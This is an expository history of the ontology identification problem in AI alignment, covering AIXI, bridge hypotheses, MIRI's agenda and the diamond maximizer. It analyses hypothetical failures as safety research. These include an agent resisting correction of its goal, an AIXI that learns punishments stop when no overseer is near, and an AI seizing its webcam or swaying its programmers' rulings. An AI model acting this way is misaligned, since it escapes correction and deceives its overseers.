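But it will not keep a realistic estimate of the risk. Suppose one hypothesis gives the agent a 10% chance of dying at each step, and another is identical except that the agent never dies. Each step the agent survives multiplies the weight of the dangerous hypothesis, relative to the safe one, by 0.9. After 50 steps, the ratio is about half a percent of its starting value. The agent never observes its own death, so no observation can raise the ratio again. Martin and colleagues proved that AIXI's estimate of the risk on the course it follows tends to 0 whatever the true risk is, although its estimate may stay high for actions it does not take.

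Programmers might instead train AIXI to avoid danger, for example by punishing it a little whenever it approaches a cliff. Bensinger replies that it would learn to predict the punishments rather than the danger. It would ignore any threat the programmers had overlooked, and it might discover that the punishments stop when nobody is near the button that delivers them. A reader of *Bridge Collapse* was less worried, because people also start with an intuitive belief in a separate mind and many revise it. This is good evidence that some learners can outgrow the belief, but AIXI's separation from the world is part of its formula, which no observation changes.

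*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) studies a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and inputs together as one sequence. Researchers had usually assumed that this would fail, apparently without analysing it in detail. Wyeth and Hutter proved that for some sequences of actions the agent never becomes reliably confident that its environment copies each action, which is the third hypothesis in Alice's table. But an adversary would have to choose those actions, and the agent itself may never produce them. If the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the agent learns any deterministic environment. The failure is therefore less general than the earlier criticism suggested, at least for prediction.

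### Bridge hypotheses

Bensinger wanted to divide each hypothesis into a physical hypothesis, which describes a world, and a *bridge hypothesis*, which identifies the events in that world that are the agent's experiences. Instead of a bridge hypothesis, AIXI has a fixed rule that its perceptions are whatever the environment program outputs.

For the heating agent, the physical hypothesis could describe the atoms in a room that contains a thermometer and a computer. The bridge hypothesis could be that the agent perceives "20 degrees" when certain transistors in the computer are on. If a fire would destroy the computer, the agent can predict that there will be no transistors and so no experience, and it can still predict how warm the room will be the next day. A program that halts can't predict the room's temperature after that, because the world it models ends when it halts. The agent can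 also represent a change to its wiring that would alter the link between the room and its experience.

Both parts need to be simple. With a complicated enough bridge, a world of one stone could account for any experience, since the bridge could list what the agent perceives at each moment. Bensinger proposes that the agent favour simple, lawful worlds with simple bridges, but concedes that he has no mathematical proof that this would work better than Solomonoff induction. In MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, Demski and Garrabrant later questioned whether an agent should have separate bridge hypotheses at all, and remarked that babies don't seem to learn that way.

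An agent with this kind of model also has a reason to protect itself. Bensinger imagines an agent that wants to turn as many tiles grey as possible. It would guard its sensors, its motor and the part of its hardware that stores its goal, because damage to any of them would mean fewer grey tiles. He treats this as an advantage over AIXI, but the agent would have the same reason to resist a programmer who wanted to correct its goal.

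### What a world-model should look like

De Blanc started with two models and looked for a map between them. The spare-change robot crashes because its new model replaces the old one, whereas people keep their everyday model and add physics to it. Dai's account of people therefore suggests a different design, in which coins and people stay in the model alongside particles and the agent learns how they relate to the particles. Demski and Garrabrant later observed that people can keep their values through radical changes in physics because those values refer to high-level things. They also asked what happens when the high-level things change.

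A map between two of AIXI's hypotheses would not solve Bensinger's problem, because neither hypothesis includes the agent. He wanted hypotheses to describe worlds instead of conversations between programs, and in the comments on *Bridge Collapse* he said that how to define "world" was an open problem. A definition can easily be too narrow. He noted that programmers at the start of the twentieth century might have assumed that every possible world consists of atoms.

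Some of Bensinger's readers thought that *updateless decision theory*, which Dai proposed in 2009, had already dealt with the problem. An agent that follows this theory considers each possible rule for turning inputs into actions, works out what would happen in every universe it cares about if its algorithm followed that rule, and adopts the rule with the best results. A commenter on *Solomonoff Cartesianism* argued that such an agent needs no special bridge hypotheses, because it looks for whatever in a universe depends on its algorithm's output. If an anvil fell on its computer, much less would depend on that output afterwards, so the agent would normally avoid the anvil.

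Another commenter replied that most of the problem remained. The agent would still need to know which universes to consider, how to recognize its own algorithm among the particles, how to relate physical laws to high-level objects, and how to cope with a new sensor. The first commenter thought a good theory of *logical uncertainty* (uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows) might solve the problem of high-level objects without further work. The second expected that problem to need separate work, much as probability theory does not specify which hypotheses to start with.

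## 2014 to 2015: ontology identification in MIRI's research agenda

MIRI's research agenda of December 2014, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), gave the name *ontology identification* to the problem of finding, inside a world-model, the high-level objects that a goal is about. It listed this problem separately from decision theory and logical uncertainty.

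They divided the research into six topics. Four concern how to design an agent that reliably pursues whatever goal it has:

| Topic | Main question |
|---|---|
| Realistic world-models | How can an agent learn about a world that contains it, and pursue goals there? |
| Decision theory | Which available action is best, given that the agent will take only one of them? |
| Logical uncertainty | How should an agent reason about consequences it has no time to work out? |
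| Vingean reflection | How can an agent trust a smarter successor whose actions it can't predict? |

The other two are corrigibility, which means an agent accepts correction from its programmers, and value learning, which means acquiring goals from data. Ontology identification comes under realistic world-models, next to naturalized induction.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted theory to come before practice, and their example was computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because a move doesn't follow from the position the way each step of a calculation follows from the last. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how a program could, in principle, search the whole tree of moves and replies. No chess program does this, but programmers know from it what their shortcuts should approximate. Soares and Fallenstein thought nobody had yet even stated the problem that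 an ideal agent in the real world would have to solve.

A chess program needs a test for checkmate, which is easy to write because the programmer decides how the program stores the board. An agent that learns its own world-model needs a similar test for its goal. Ontology identification comes in here because no programmer decided how that model stores the world.

### The problem as posed

The agenda states the problem as two questions. The first is how to find, in a given world-model, the ontology in which a given goal is expressed. The second is "What types of world models are amenable to ontology identification?"

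De Blanc's agent faced a crisis when it moved from an old model to a new one. In the agenda's version, the problem of ontology identification arises with one goal and one model, even if neither changes. If the agent learned its model from data, the programmers face the problem as soon as they want to give it a goal. An ontological crisis is then when an agent has to solve the problem again because its model has changed.

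The second question leaves open the possibility that a goal's terms can't be found in some models. Programmers might therefore have to build agents that learn only models in which those terms are easy to find. De Blanc took both models as given and looked only for a map between them.

The same difficulty arises when an agent learns values from examples of outcomes that programmers have labelled good or bad. Labels attached to states of the agent's model may lose their meaning when the model changes. If the programmers instead label observations, such as camera images, the agent first has to work out what the labels refer to in its model. In discussing value learning, Soares and Fallenstein therefore ask how an agent could build multi-level models from sense data "in a manner amenable to ontology identification". Multi-level models describe the same things at several levels of detail, such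 as wings and atoms.

The agenda's topics had to be useful for alignment in particular, and Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge that some people thought decision theory and logical uncertainty sounded more like general AI research. This objection applies less to ontology identification. An agent that only maximizes a reward signal never needs to find atoms in its model. Soares and Fallenstein think such an agent might well become superintelligent, so ordinary progress in AI could leave the problem unsolved.

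### Three parts of a score

Soares worked out the details in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, one of six reports that accompanied the agenda. He asks how to measure an agent's success in the real world, even with unlimited computing power. Such a measure requires a set of environments to test the agent in, a distribution that weights them, and a rule for scoring the agent in each one.

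Solomonoff's prediction problem has all three. The environments and their weights are those of Solomonoff induction. For the score, the agent states a probability before each bit appears that it will be a 1. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the bit that does appear. If it was 90% sure of that bit, it scores log₂ 0.9, or about −0.15. If it was 90% sure of the other one, it scores log₂ 0.1, or about −3.32. Writing *M* for a program, ℓ(*M*) for its length in bits, *M*ₜ for its bit at step *t*, and *A*ₜ for the agent's probability of a 1, the agent's total score is:

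$$\sum_{M}2^{-\ell(M)}\sum_{t}\big[M_t\log A_t+(1-M_t)\log(1-A_t)\big]$$

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter scored agents that also act. They kept the programs and the weights, but replaced the prediction score with R_M(A), the total reward that agent *A* receives in environment *M*:

$$\sum_{M}2^{-\ell(M)}R_M(A)$$

All three parts become unclear when the agent is inside the environment. Most programs don't contain the agent being tested, so it would be strange to test it in all of them, but researchers had no precise definition of what it means for a program to contain an algorithm. Without a set of possible worlds, they could not say how to give simpler ones more weight. Scoring predictions is also harder, because the agent can change what it has to predict. For example, an agent that switched off the lights could predict its camera images almost perfectly. Soares asks whether an agent should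 score better for making its environment more predictable.

Limiting the predictor to short, fast programs does not help either. Suppose it considers only programs of limited length that take at most *t* steps to produce each bit. Running them all takes the predictor more than *t* steps per turn. A world that contains the predictor must also carry out those steps, so it exceeds the limit and the predictor gives it a probability of zero. Soares concludes that an agent in the world must reason about a world it cannot compute, which makes naturalized induction depend on a theory of logical uncertainty.

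### The Heating Up game

Soares uses a game to show what Legg and Hutter's measure leaves out. An agent faces a box that contains ten prizes. It can take one prize, or it can crack the box open and take all ten. Cracking the box requires a very long calculation, and calculating produces heat. The box contains a thermometer and destroys all the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The rewards are:

| Action | Agent stays cool | Agent overheats |
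|---|---|---|
| Take one prize | 1 | 0 |
| Crack the box | 10 | 0 |

Two agents could both find the code and send it to the box, one with efficient hardware that stays cool and the other with hardware that overheats. The first should get 10 and the second 0. But every environment in Legg and Hutter's measure receives only the agents' actions, which are identical here, so it has to reward both agents equally and cannot represent the game.

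A designer could repair this case by sending the environment a temperature along with each action, but a running computer affects its surroundings in many other ways. Soares and Fallenstein mention the evolved circuit that worked as a radio. The evolutionary search would not have found that design if it had used a simulated circuit board with only the features that seemed relevant.

In *A Guide to MIRI's Research*, Soares describes a more general arrangement in which the universe is a computer program with one function missing. Someone supplies an agent as that function, and the examiner runs the completed program and scores the agent. To represent the Heating Up game, the program would have to run the agent step by step on simulated hardware. If it only called the agent for an answer, it would again leave out the heat.

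Running the universe shows how many prizes the agent gets, but Soares also wants to know whether it could have got more. If the agent and its universe are both deterministic, the agent will take exactly one action, so it is unclear what "would happen" if it took another. This is the main question of decision theory, so the game belongs to both topics.

The agenda still treats ontology identification and decision theory as separate problems. Its decision problem is to find the best action, given an environment, an agent inside it and a set of preferences. The preferences must already apply to the environment as described. Ontology identification would make them apply to a model the agent had learned, but would not determine what would happen if the agent took an action it does not actually take. Solving either problem would leave the other open, so later work on abstraction could make progress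 on goals and world-models without contributing to decision theory.

### Finding a goal inside a program

Since an agent can fake its observations, Soares wants the score to depend on outcomes. Sensors that are hard to deceive don't remove the problem, because the agent will do what the designers want only if that is the easiest way to produce the right signals.

In Hutter's setting, an outcome consists of a program and a record of the agent's actions and observations. People's goals are about things like money, efficient flight paths or flourishing humans, but the program need not label any of these. To avoid philosophical questions about flourishing, Soares assumes a goal with a definite physical meaning, the amount of diamond in the world, though the scoring rule must still identify the atoms in the program.

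The heating agent's goal shows how this can go wrong. Suppose one program stores a list of the atoms in a room, with the mass and speed of each. A scoring rule can multiply each mass by the square of the speed and average the results, which gives a number proportional to the temperature of the gas. A second program describes the same room with quantum mechanics. It stores a large table of numbers for possible arrangements of the whole room, instead of a list of atoms with definite speeds. If the scoring rule reads the same places in memory as before, it will calculate a meaningless temperature from whatever numbers are there. This is worse than the crash of Dai's spare-change robot, because a crash is easier to notice.

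A more flexible rule, if it is complicated enough, can find a warm room in any program, because the rule itself can contain the answer. Bensinger's bridge hypotheses have the same weakness. A good method would need to limit how much of the answer the rule can supply, and Soares does not propose such a limit.

He does think it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamond in it has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms. An accurate quantum model would still contain systems that match what people call atoms, much as an atomic model contains systems that match what they call water. He offers this as an intuition, but it needs an argument, because two models can make the same predictions with different latent variables. If he is right, the problem is to find the corresponding part; otherwise, some accurate models may not have one. Wentworth and Lorell later looked for conditions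 that guarantee a corresponding part.

The agenda's question about types of model involves a conflict between including the real world and being able to find things in the model. Soares wants a set of environments that definitely includes the real world, even if present-day physics is wrong. The set of all computer programs assumes very little about physics, which helps with learning, but the scoring rule can then assume very little about where a program stores anything. If programmers allowed only programs that list atoms, they could find the atoms easily, but the set might exclude the real world. MIRI's *Aligning advanced AI with human interests* describes the aim as modelling the world so that both the agent's physical state and the outcomes its programmers want can be found in the model, but it does not specify what kind of model would allow this.

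Soares concludes that one must be able to find "the flawed and leaky abstractions with respect to which our goals are defined" in a model of reality whose physics is unknown and perhaps surprising. Programmers call an abstraction leaky when the details it is supposed to hide still make a difference. For example, a single temperature describes a room well until someone opens a window in winter and one side becomes colder than the other. The physics does not determine whether such a room is "at 20 degrees", so even a perfect account of the atoms would not always settle whether a goal defined in terms of room temperature had been met.

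This passage matters for the later history because Soares treats abstractions as the thing to look for, four years before Wentworth began working on them. Their use of the same word is weak evidence of influence, but they were looking for much the same thing. Soares doesn't define abstraction and mentions it mainly to explain why a goal won't match a model neatly, whereas Wentworth started by asking what an abstraction is.

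### A problem without a method

Neither the agenda nor Soares's report offers a way to carry out the search. Soares calls de Blanc's paper a preliminary examination and says the problem remains open. His later guide for new researchers recommends only two readings on the subject, de Blanc's paper and his own report.

De Blanc's method doesn't fit the new version of the problem because it requires two finite models. An arbitrary program may have infinitely many states, and the goal "a room at 20 degrees" is not a model. Programmers could write out the classical physics behind the goal and use that as the old model, but de Blanc thought the method was intractable for large models.

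Soares and Fallenstein had chosen topics on which they believed researchers could make progress immediately. The papers on ontology identification only partly support this belief, because they made the problem more precise but left researchers with no obvious next step. When Soares and Fallenstein revised the agenda under the title *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, they added that it was less clear whether its problems could be fully solved. Researchers also had little to experiment on. Pärnpuu observed in 2016 that the problem had not yet arisen in practice, because programmers still controlled their systems' models and could intervene by hand.

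The AI Alignment Forum post *a sketch of a value learning sovereign* was an attempt to fit the problem into a larger design. It describes an AI that infers a person's ontology and utility function from the person's behaviour and then acts on them independently. To use its own, better model of the world, the AI needs a stochastic map φ from histories in its ontology to histories in the person's. The AI's utility function is then de Blanc's U∘φ, applied to whole histories, and the post refers to his paper for a way to find φ.

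The post also considers a design that needs no map, in which the AI searches for the plan with the best results according to the person's own model. The AI would be better than the person at finding plans, but it would give up its ability to predict their consequences more accurately, so it would ignore any danger the person's model omitted.

A commenter questioned whether the problem deserved separate study, arguing that any successful way of learning human goals would have to deal with ontology identification, so solving a special case might add nothing. The approaches the commenter knew of avoided the problem by working from human behaviour. The commenter conceded, however, that imitating people, or planning with their ontology, would work well only if people could model the world as well as the AI. The post's author replied that easier versions of ontology identification might help an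 AI with concrete physical tasks, but became more interested in methods that use the AI's predictions without looking at its internal representation. Another reader defended problems such as naturalized induction as a starting point for a general theory of intelligence, whether or not they were steps toward a safe design.

The commenter also doubted that multi-level models would be enough, because people don't store facts about a dog as summaries of physical data at any level of detail, even though those facts depend on physics. The author agreed, and wanted a model in which high-level facts are probably not a function of low-level ones. Such a model would differ from U∘φ, which calculates the value of every state from the new model's description of it. The author thought it plausible that a few researchers could, within a few years, produce useful models for goals such as making diamonds.

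## 2015: the diamond maximizer

Soares had used the goal of making diamonds to avoid arguments about human flourishing. In April 2015, it became a test problem in its own right when Yudkowsky (2015), in the Arbital article *Diamond maximizer*, asked for a description of a program that would create about as much diamond as any agent physically could. The program may run on an impossibly large computer. If nobody can describe it even then, alignment must be hard for some reason besides the complexity of human values and the limits of real computers.

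Yudkowsky defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. The utility of a whole history of the universe is the total time that carbon atoms spend in this state, measured along each atom's own path to allow for relativity. A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, so it adds about 10²² atom-years for every year it exists.

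An early version of this definition mistakenly required bonds to three other carbon atoms, until a reader, Malcolm Ocean, asked whether the number should be four. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours form graphite, so a program that followed the early version perfectly would have filled the universe with graphite.

The full problem includes much of MIRI's agenda. The agent runs on a physical computer, so it has to understand that an anvil could destroy that computer, and it needs a suitable decision theory if other agents can predict its choices. Yudkowsky therefore also describes an *unreflective* diamond maximizer, which runs on a computer outside the physical world, as AIXI does, and never meets another agent that predicts its choices. He thought it plausible that ontology identification was the main difficulty left in this version.

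### Unknown substrate and unknown representation

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, which Pärnpuu attributed to Yudkowsky in 2016, contains the attempts to solve the unreflective version. It distinguishes two difficulties. With an *unknown substrate*, the programmers don't know what diamonds are ultimately made of. They can define carbon by its protons and protons by their quarks, but quarks may consist of something else. With an *unknown representation*, the programmers know what a diamond is but can't find diamonds in the agent's model.

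Either difficulty can occur without the other. A programmer who designed the model's data format knows where it represents carbon, but may be wrong about what carbon is. A physicist with a complete and correct theory might still be unable to find where a learned model represents carbon.

The first attempt starts from AIXI-tl, a resource-limited version of AIXI. In *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter designed it to be more intelligent than any other agent with the same limits on time (*t*) and program length (*l*). Arbital describes its hypotheses as all programs shorter than *l* bits that run in less than time *t*. To make it maximize diamonds instead of reward, the programmers need a rule that takes any such program and returns the amount of diamond in the world the program describes.

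The programmers can interpret a program's output because it has to match the webcam signal, whose format they know, but they know nothing about the format of the rest of the program. One program might contain a model of every atom in the room, in a code that nobody can read. Another might predict the webcam by simulating a large universe in which a superintelligent civilization evolves, and then giving that civilization a reason to predict AIXI-tl's inputs. To find the diamonds, the rule would have to decode that universe, locate the civilization, read its thoughts and pick out a concept resembling diamond. Even then, it would work only if someone there had already worked out how much diamond exists in AIXI-tl's world. If the programmers instead gave AIXI-tl a goal about the webcam signal, it would show itself pictures of diamonds.

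### AIXI-atomic

The next attempt avoids the problem of an unknown representation by fixing the data format in advance. Hypothetical programmers around 1900, who know about atoms but not nuclei, build an agent called AIXI-atomic. Its only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. Every hypothesis uses the same format, which represents each carbon atom as the number 6 and follows each atom with a list of the atoms bonded to it. The utility function measures diamond by counting the 6s whose lists contain exactly four 6s.

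Classical physics fails even for everyday phenomena, since it predicts that a hot object gives off unlimited energy at short wavelengths. The thought experiment therefore assumes that AIXI-atomic's simulations include whatever extra rules are needed to match everything the programmers have observed. A list of atoms also does not indicate which of them make up the agent, so the programmers supply a fixed rule that turns simulated light striking a simulated webcam into the signal AIXI-atomic should expect. Bensinger wanted agents to learn such bridge rules for themselves, and supplying the rule sets aside most of naturalized induction.

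If *P(h)* is the current probability of universe *h*, and *D(h, a)* is the amount of diamond expected there after action *a*, the agent chooses the action with the largest value of:

$$\sum_h P(h)\,D(h,a)$$

For longer plans, the agent assumes that it will keep learning and choosing in the same way. The procedure is precisely specified and should work in a universe of classical atoms.

In the real universe, AIXI-atomic eventually sees the results of quantum experiments. People would conclude that a carbon atom had been a nucleus with six protons all along, but AIXI-atomic can't, because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest atomic universe that fits the data contains an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to AIXI-atomic's webcam. The agent then tries to increase the amount of diamond in the outer universe, where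 it believes the computer stands. It places no value on the diamonds it sees through its webcam, which it takes to be simulated.

Arbital concludes only that it is not obvious how such an agent would behave. Pärnpuu reproduces a table from 2011 in which Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, rated the dangers of different ontological crises. He rated the danger of a completely scrambled utility function as low if the AI could not influence it and very high if it could. AIXI-atomic might fit either description, depending on whether it thinks its actions can affect the outer universe. Armstrong gave the highest rating to a utility function with a lot of noise added, because people would struggle to detect the change.

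### Zero probability and constant utility

Although AIXI-atomic seems to have a false belief, adding universes made of quarks to its hypotheses does not help on its own. The utility function depends on entries marked 6, and a quark universe has none, so the function returns 0 whatever happens there.

Arbital points out that an agent that gives quark universes zero probability behaves exactly like one that gives them constant utility. Let *A* be the set of atomic universes, *Q* the set of quark universes, and *c* the constant. The expected utility of an action is:

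$$\sum_{h\in A}P(h)\,D(h,a)+c\sum_{h\in Q}P(h)$$

The agent's action can't change which kind of universe it has been living in, so the second term is the same for every action and does not affect the choice. An agent that rules out quark universes has no second term. Its probabilities for the atomic universes are all larger by the same factor, which does not change the ranking of the actions either.

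Suppose the agent puts a probability of 0.999999 on a quark universe and the remaining millionth on an atomic universe with a giant computer in it. It can run a diamond press or send a signal that might influence the outer universe:

| | Diamonds if quarks are real | Diamonds in the outer atomic universe |
|---|---|---|
| Run the press | 1,000 | 0 |
| Send the signal | 0 | 2 |

If the agent assigns a constant utility of 0 to quark universes, it values the press at 0 and the signal at 0.000002, so it sends the signal. An agent that gives quark universes zero probability values the press at 0 and the signal at 2, so it also sends the signal. Someone who wanted ordinary diamonds would value the press at about 1,000. The first agent's almost entirely correct beliefs about physics make no difference to what it does.

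Programmers today could repeat the construction with quantum fields in place of atoms. But physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century, and the construction would fail in the same way if they later found something more fundamental. Arbital therefore recommends a design that does not depend on knowing the final physics or, failing that, a prominent warning that the design assumes the final physics is known.

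The article calls the missing step *utility rebinding*, which means redefining "carbon atom" in the utility function as "nucleus with six protons" once the model contains nuclei. It overstates the gap in adding that nobody had proposed even a candidate formula for this, since de Blanc had published one for finite models four years earlier. But his formula would not have fixed AIXI-atomic, which never adopts a nuclear model that its goal could be translated into. The formula also matches whole states of the world with one another and cannot refer to an object within a state, such as a carbon atom.

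A learning agent would also probably find a more efficient way to store information about diamonds long before it discovered physics below the level of quarks. The new format would break a hand-written utility function just as thoroughly as the new physics would.

### Finding diamond in a learned model

AIXI-tl can use any program to explain its inputs, so programmers don't know how to find diamonds in its explanations. Arbital suggests narrowing the hypotheses to a *transparent* kind, in which programmers know how to look up objects, categories and causes. The narrower set could still contain an explanation for any computable sequence of inputs. The article's example, which it calls unrealistic, is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of variables joined by arrows from causes to effects and repeated at each time step. A utility function can look up what caused an image in such a network, whereas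 an arbitrary program may not contain anything labelled as a cause.

The hope is that in a rich enough language of this kind, the simplest accurate model of the world would already include diamond as a category, perhaps as number 803,844. But the simplest network might instead describe a computer running another program that contains the real model, the same problem as AIXI-atomic's giant computer. The proposal also relies on diamond being a *natural* category, one that a good model would contain regardless of who built it, and the article does not define what makes a category natural. Wentworth and Lorell later tried to define this in their work on natural latents.

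If the model does contain the category, the programmers still have to find it. They could search for things *W* that are each made of six *X* near six *Y* and six *Z*, and share *X*s with four other *W*s in a tetrahedral pattern. In present-day physics *X*, *Y* and *Z* are electrons, protons and neutrons, but the description doesn't name them, so it would still apply after a new discovery about what protons are made of. The same search could run again whenever the model changed.

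To write the description, the programmers have to guess how the model will represent carbon, and even a small mistake can affect what the search finds. The description above requires six neutrons, but about 1.1% of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has seven. An atom fails the test if it or any of its four neighbours is carbon-13, so the search would miss about 5% of the atoms in a natural diamond, even though they count as diamond under Yudkowsky's own definition.

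Bill Hibbard had already proposed goals of this type in *Model-based Utility Functions*. To define such a goal, the designer writes specifications that will match certain objects in whatever model the agent learns. His *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) works through small examples. In one, the agent spends a long period learning about its environment under a temporary training goal, then switches to its permanent goal of choosing an action equal to "the environment variable that is observed". This specification matches a variable *s* in the learned model. The agent can predict *s* correctly at three of every four steps and has an even chance at the fourth, so its average utility is 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.875.

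Arbital calls for a toy problem much like Hibbard's, in which an agent learns a simple network, a program finds the goal's object in it, and the agent acts on the result. But in Arbital's version the object should be further from the senses, such as the cause of the cause of the sense data. New information should then change the model, and the agent should smoothly adjust what it pursues. Hibbard's agent has only one variable that fits the description, and its model does not change after the switch. The example therefore shows that matching by description can work, but does not test it on an ontological crisis.

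The programmers could show the agent labelled pictures instead of describing diamonds to it, and define diamond as whatever caused the pictures with that label. But a picture of a diamond has many causes, including the light that entered the camera, the stone, and the pressure deep in the Earth that formed the stone. A varied set of pictures might rule some of these out. The article also describes a stranger problem, which it credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Distant superintelligences could simulate many copies of the agent, each with the same evidence as the original. The agent would then have to conclude that it was probably one of the copies, in which case the cause of its pictures would be whatever the simulators chose. This problem arises only if the agent is advanced enough to reason about such beings and the simulators have a reason to run the simulations.

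An AI that found several possible matches could ask its programmers which one they meant. The Arbital article favors this over pursuing a weighted mixture of the matches, as de Blanc's agent in effect does when it gives the middle cell of its corridor a utility of 0.503. But the AI needs to know who its programmers are. If its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms, it may lose track of them when it loses track of diamonds. If the goal identifies them by a particular webcam, the AI may just take control of the webcam, and it can't switch to a new one. The AI may also have a motive to influence the answer, since a ruling that graphite counts as diamond would make its job much easier. The article therefore calls for a proof that the agent would treat the meaning of its goal as a fact about the past, which its actions can't change.

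### Maps with several levels

A realistic agent would not model the whole world atom by atom. Arbital describes a *multi-level map*, in which the agent represents an aeroplane as having wings when thinking about aerodynamics and as made of atoms when thinking about chemistry. The agent knows that the wings consist of atoms but rarely works out the details. If its goal referred to diamond at a high level of the map, a discovery about nuclei would change the lower levels but might not affect the goal. Dai had described people as coping with physics in much the same way.

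Nobody had a mathematical account of such maps. Soares and Fallenstein had asked for multi-level models the year before, but according to the article, no one had proposed a way to do probability theory with them, even with unlimited computing power. The article suggests starting with a two-level model, perhaps of a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The upper level would describe the addition and the lower level the logic gates. A satisfactory theory would let the agent fill in only part of the lower level, handle components that behave randomly, and learn from evidence how the levels are related, without a programmer building in the relation.

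Without such a theory, the proposal mostly describes what a solution would look like rather than providing one. The article also warns that building efficient maps from sense data, and using them to find good actions, could be the entire problem of general AI. It therefore limits the research goal to analyzing rebinding for agents with unlimited computing power.

### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Rebinding can also require a decision that no fact about the world settles. Once a diamond maximizer knows about neutrons, it discovers carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. The programmers of 1900 had only said "carbon", without specifying whether carbon-14 counts. Yudkowsky's definition in *Diamond maximizer* includes it by allowing any number of neutrons, but he could write that only because he already knew about neutrons.

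The choice looks arbitrary for diamonds, but Arbital argues that people face the same kind of choice about chimpanzees. Someone who has met only humans and inanimate objects can care about "persons" without defining the word. Chimpanzee brains are built much like human ones but have smaller frontal cortexes. Chimpanzees can plan and feel empathy but lack recursive language. Even if scientists knew every such fact, people would still have to decide how much to care about chimpanzees. Anyone who redefined "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities would have made that decision, perhaps without noticing.

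A formula for rebinding might therefore settle moral questions without anyone noticing. The article suggests separating out a purely technical part, such as how to rebind "carbon" if carbon-12 were the only isotope, or how to make sure the new definition includes at least carbon-12 and marks the other cases as questions for the programmers. This division seems sensible, though a program would need some idea of what people care about to recognize which cases are doubtful. *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a later LessWrong post about a version of the problem studied by Christiano's Alignment Research Center, raises the related puzzle of where a program would get the information about values that it needs for the hard cases if people label only factual examples. One answer in the discussion was that people come to share one another's concepts after a few examples and can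 often tell when they have succeeded.

A comment on *What I mean by alignment is in large part about making cognition aimable at all* (Soares, 2023) considers what an AI left to decide for itself might do if it wanted to make water and then learned that some water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. Parts of the AI might fight over which kind is real water and undo each other's work. The AI might decide after reflection that it wants only heavy water, or it might divide its resources 90 to 10 between the two. The commenter doubted that it matters whether choosing heavy water is called a change of goal or a discovery about what the goal had meant, since the AI would behave the same way. The choice would still matter to a programmer who wanted ordinary water.

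### Christiano's objection

Christiano doubted from the start that making diamonds was much easier than the problem people cared about. In the comments on Arbital's article, he argued that the difficulty comes from how the article sets up the problem. Diamond is so easy to define that researchers are tempted to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. He thought everyone agreed that this approach would not work for human values, and he considered it almost as obvious that it would not work for diamonds.

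The proposals Christiano took seriously define an AI's behaviour in terms of what it perceives. Such an AI has to learn what the word "programmer" refers to in a world it does not yet understand. If its beliefs about physics change, it can relearn the word through the same process. More probably, its beliefs about programmers and physics would adjust together, just as people who learned about atoms still knew who their friends were. Six months later, after several discussions, Christiano still considered the objection serious, and he reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had reached it independently. When he pressed people at MIRI, they fell back on a subtler justification that he had not seen published.

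He granted that making an agent care about things in the world itself is a real problem, but he thought ontology identification was a very strange way to describe or attack it.

Christiano's argument is convincing against AIXI-atomic as a model of how anyone would build an AI. The article partly agrees, since it presents the problem as one more reason not to write a utility function by hand. It also suggests that programmers might avoid the problem in practice if an AI's algorithms were fixed and its representation changed slowly enough for people to follow. The argument is weaker as a solution, because an AI that learns "diamond" from what it perceives may learn a concept that also covers convincing pictures of diamonds. That error may survive every change in the AI's physics, because pictures and stones both still exist in the new theory. This problem, which Christiano grants, is most of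 what remains of the unknown representation once a machine learns its own model. His objection deals more fully with the unknown substrate, at least for an AI whose concepts can change along with its physics.

### Learning to want diamonds

Animals solve a modest version of the problem. They need fat and sugar, which they can't define, and they find them with tongues and noses that react to chemicals. Films and video games have replaced much of people's real visual experience, but imitation fat and sugar have replaced much less of the real thing, which suggests that taste is harder to fool than sight. The article's proposals rely on webcams and pictures and ignore senses like taste. A designer could give an agent a sensor that reacts to diamond, much as a tongue reacts to sugar, and let the agent base its concept of diamond on what the sensor detects.

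This would help, but even a sense that is difficult to fool can be fooled. Artificial sweeteners taste sweet, and jewellers' testers that measure how fast a stone conducts heat can mistake moissanite, a form of silicon carbide, for diamond. A second difficulty is that an agent rewarded for touching diamond could touch the same stone for ever, whereas an animal has to keep finding food because eating uses it up. The agent's designer would still need a way to make it want more diamonds, including ones it never touches.

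Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, took a similar approach with current methods. He noted that some people come to value diamonds without anyone giving them a precise definition. His proposal starts with a large model that has already learned about the world from images and other data, and so probably has a concept of diamond. Trainers put the model in control of a robot, rewarding it for approaching diamonds and penalizing it for approaching sapphires, chairs or shiny white objects that are not diamonds. Turner expects this training to tie the robot's decisions to its existing concept, so that it seeks typical diamonds without anyone having to decide which impurities to allow. As the robot learns more about the world, further rewards should keep strengthening that concept and prevent a stranger one from replacing it. Turner stresses that this is a story about how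 training might go, not the result of an experiment.

Soares replied in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer problem* that the robot would probably acquire many related goals, such as being near diamonds or collecting glittering things, and that nobody could predict which would survive once it began to reflect on them. He also objected that Yudkowsky's problem was never to build an AI that makes a little diamond. In his 2023 post, he described the problem as an attempt to interest researchers in building a mind with something like a "goal slot", a distinct place for a goal that the rest of the mind reliably serves. The 2015 article has a different emphasis. AIXI-atomic has a goal slot by construction, and it fails because its programmers don't know what to put in it.

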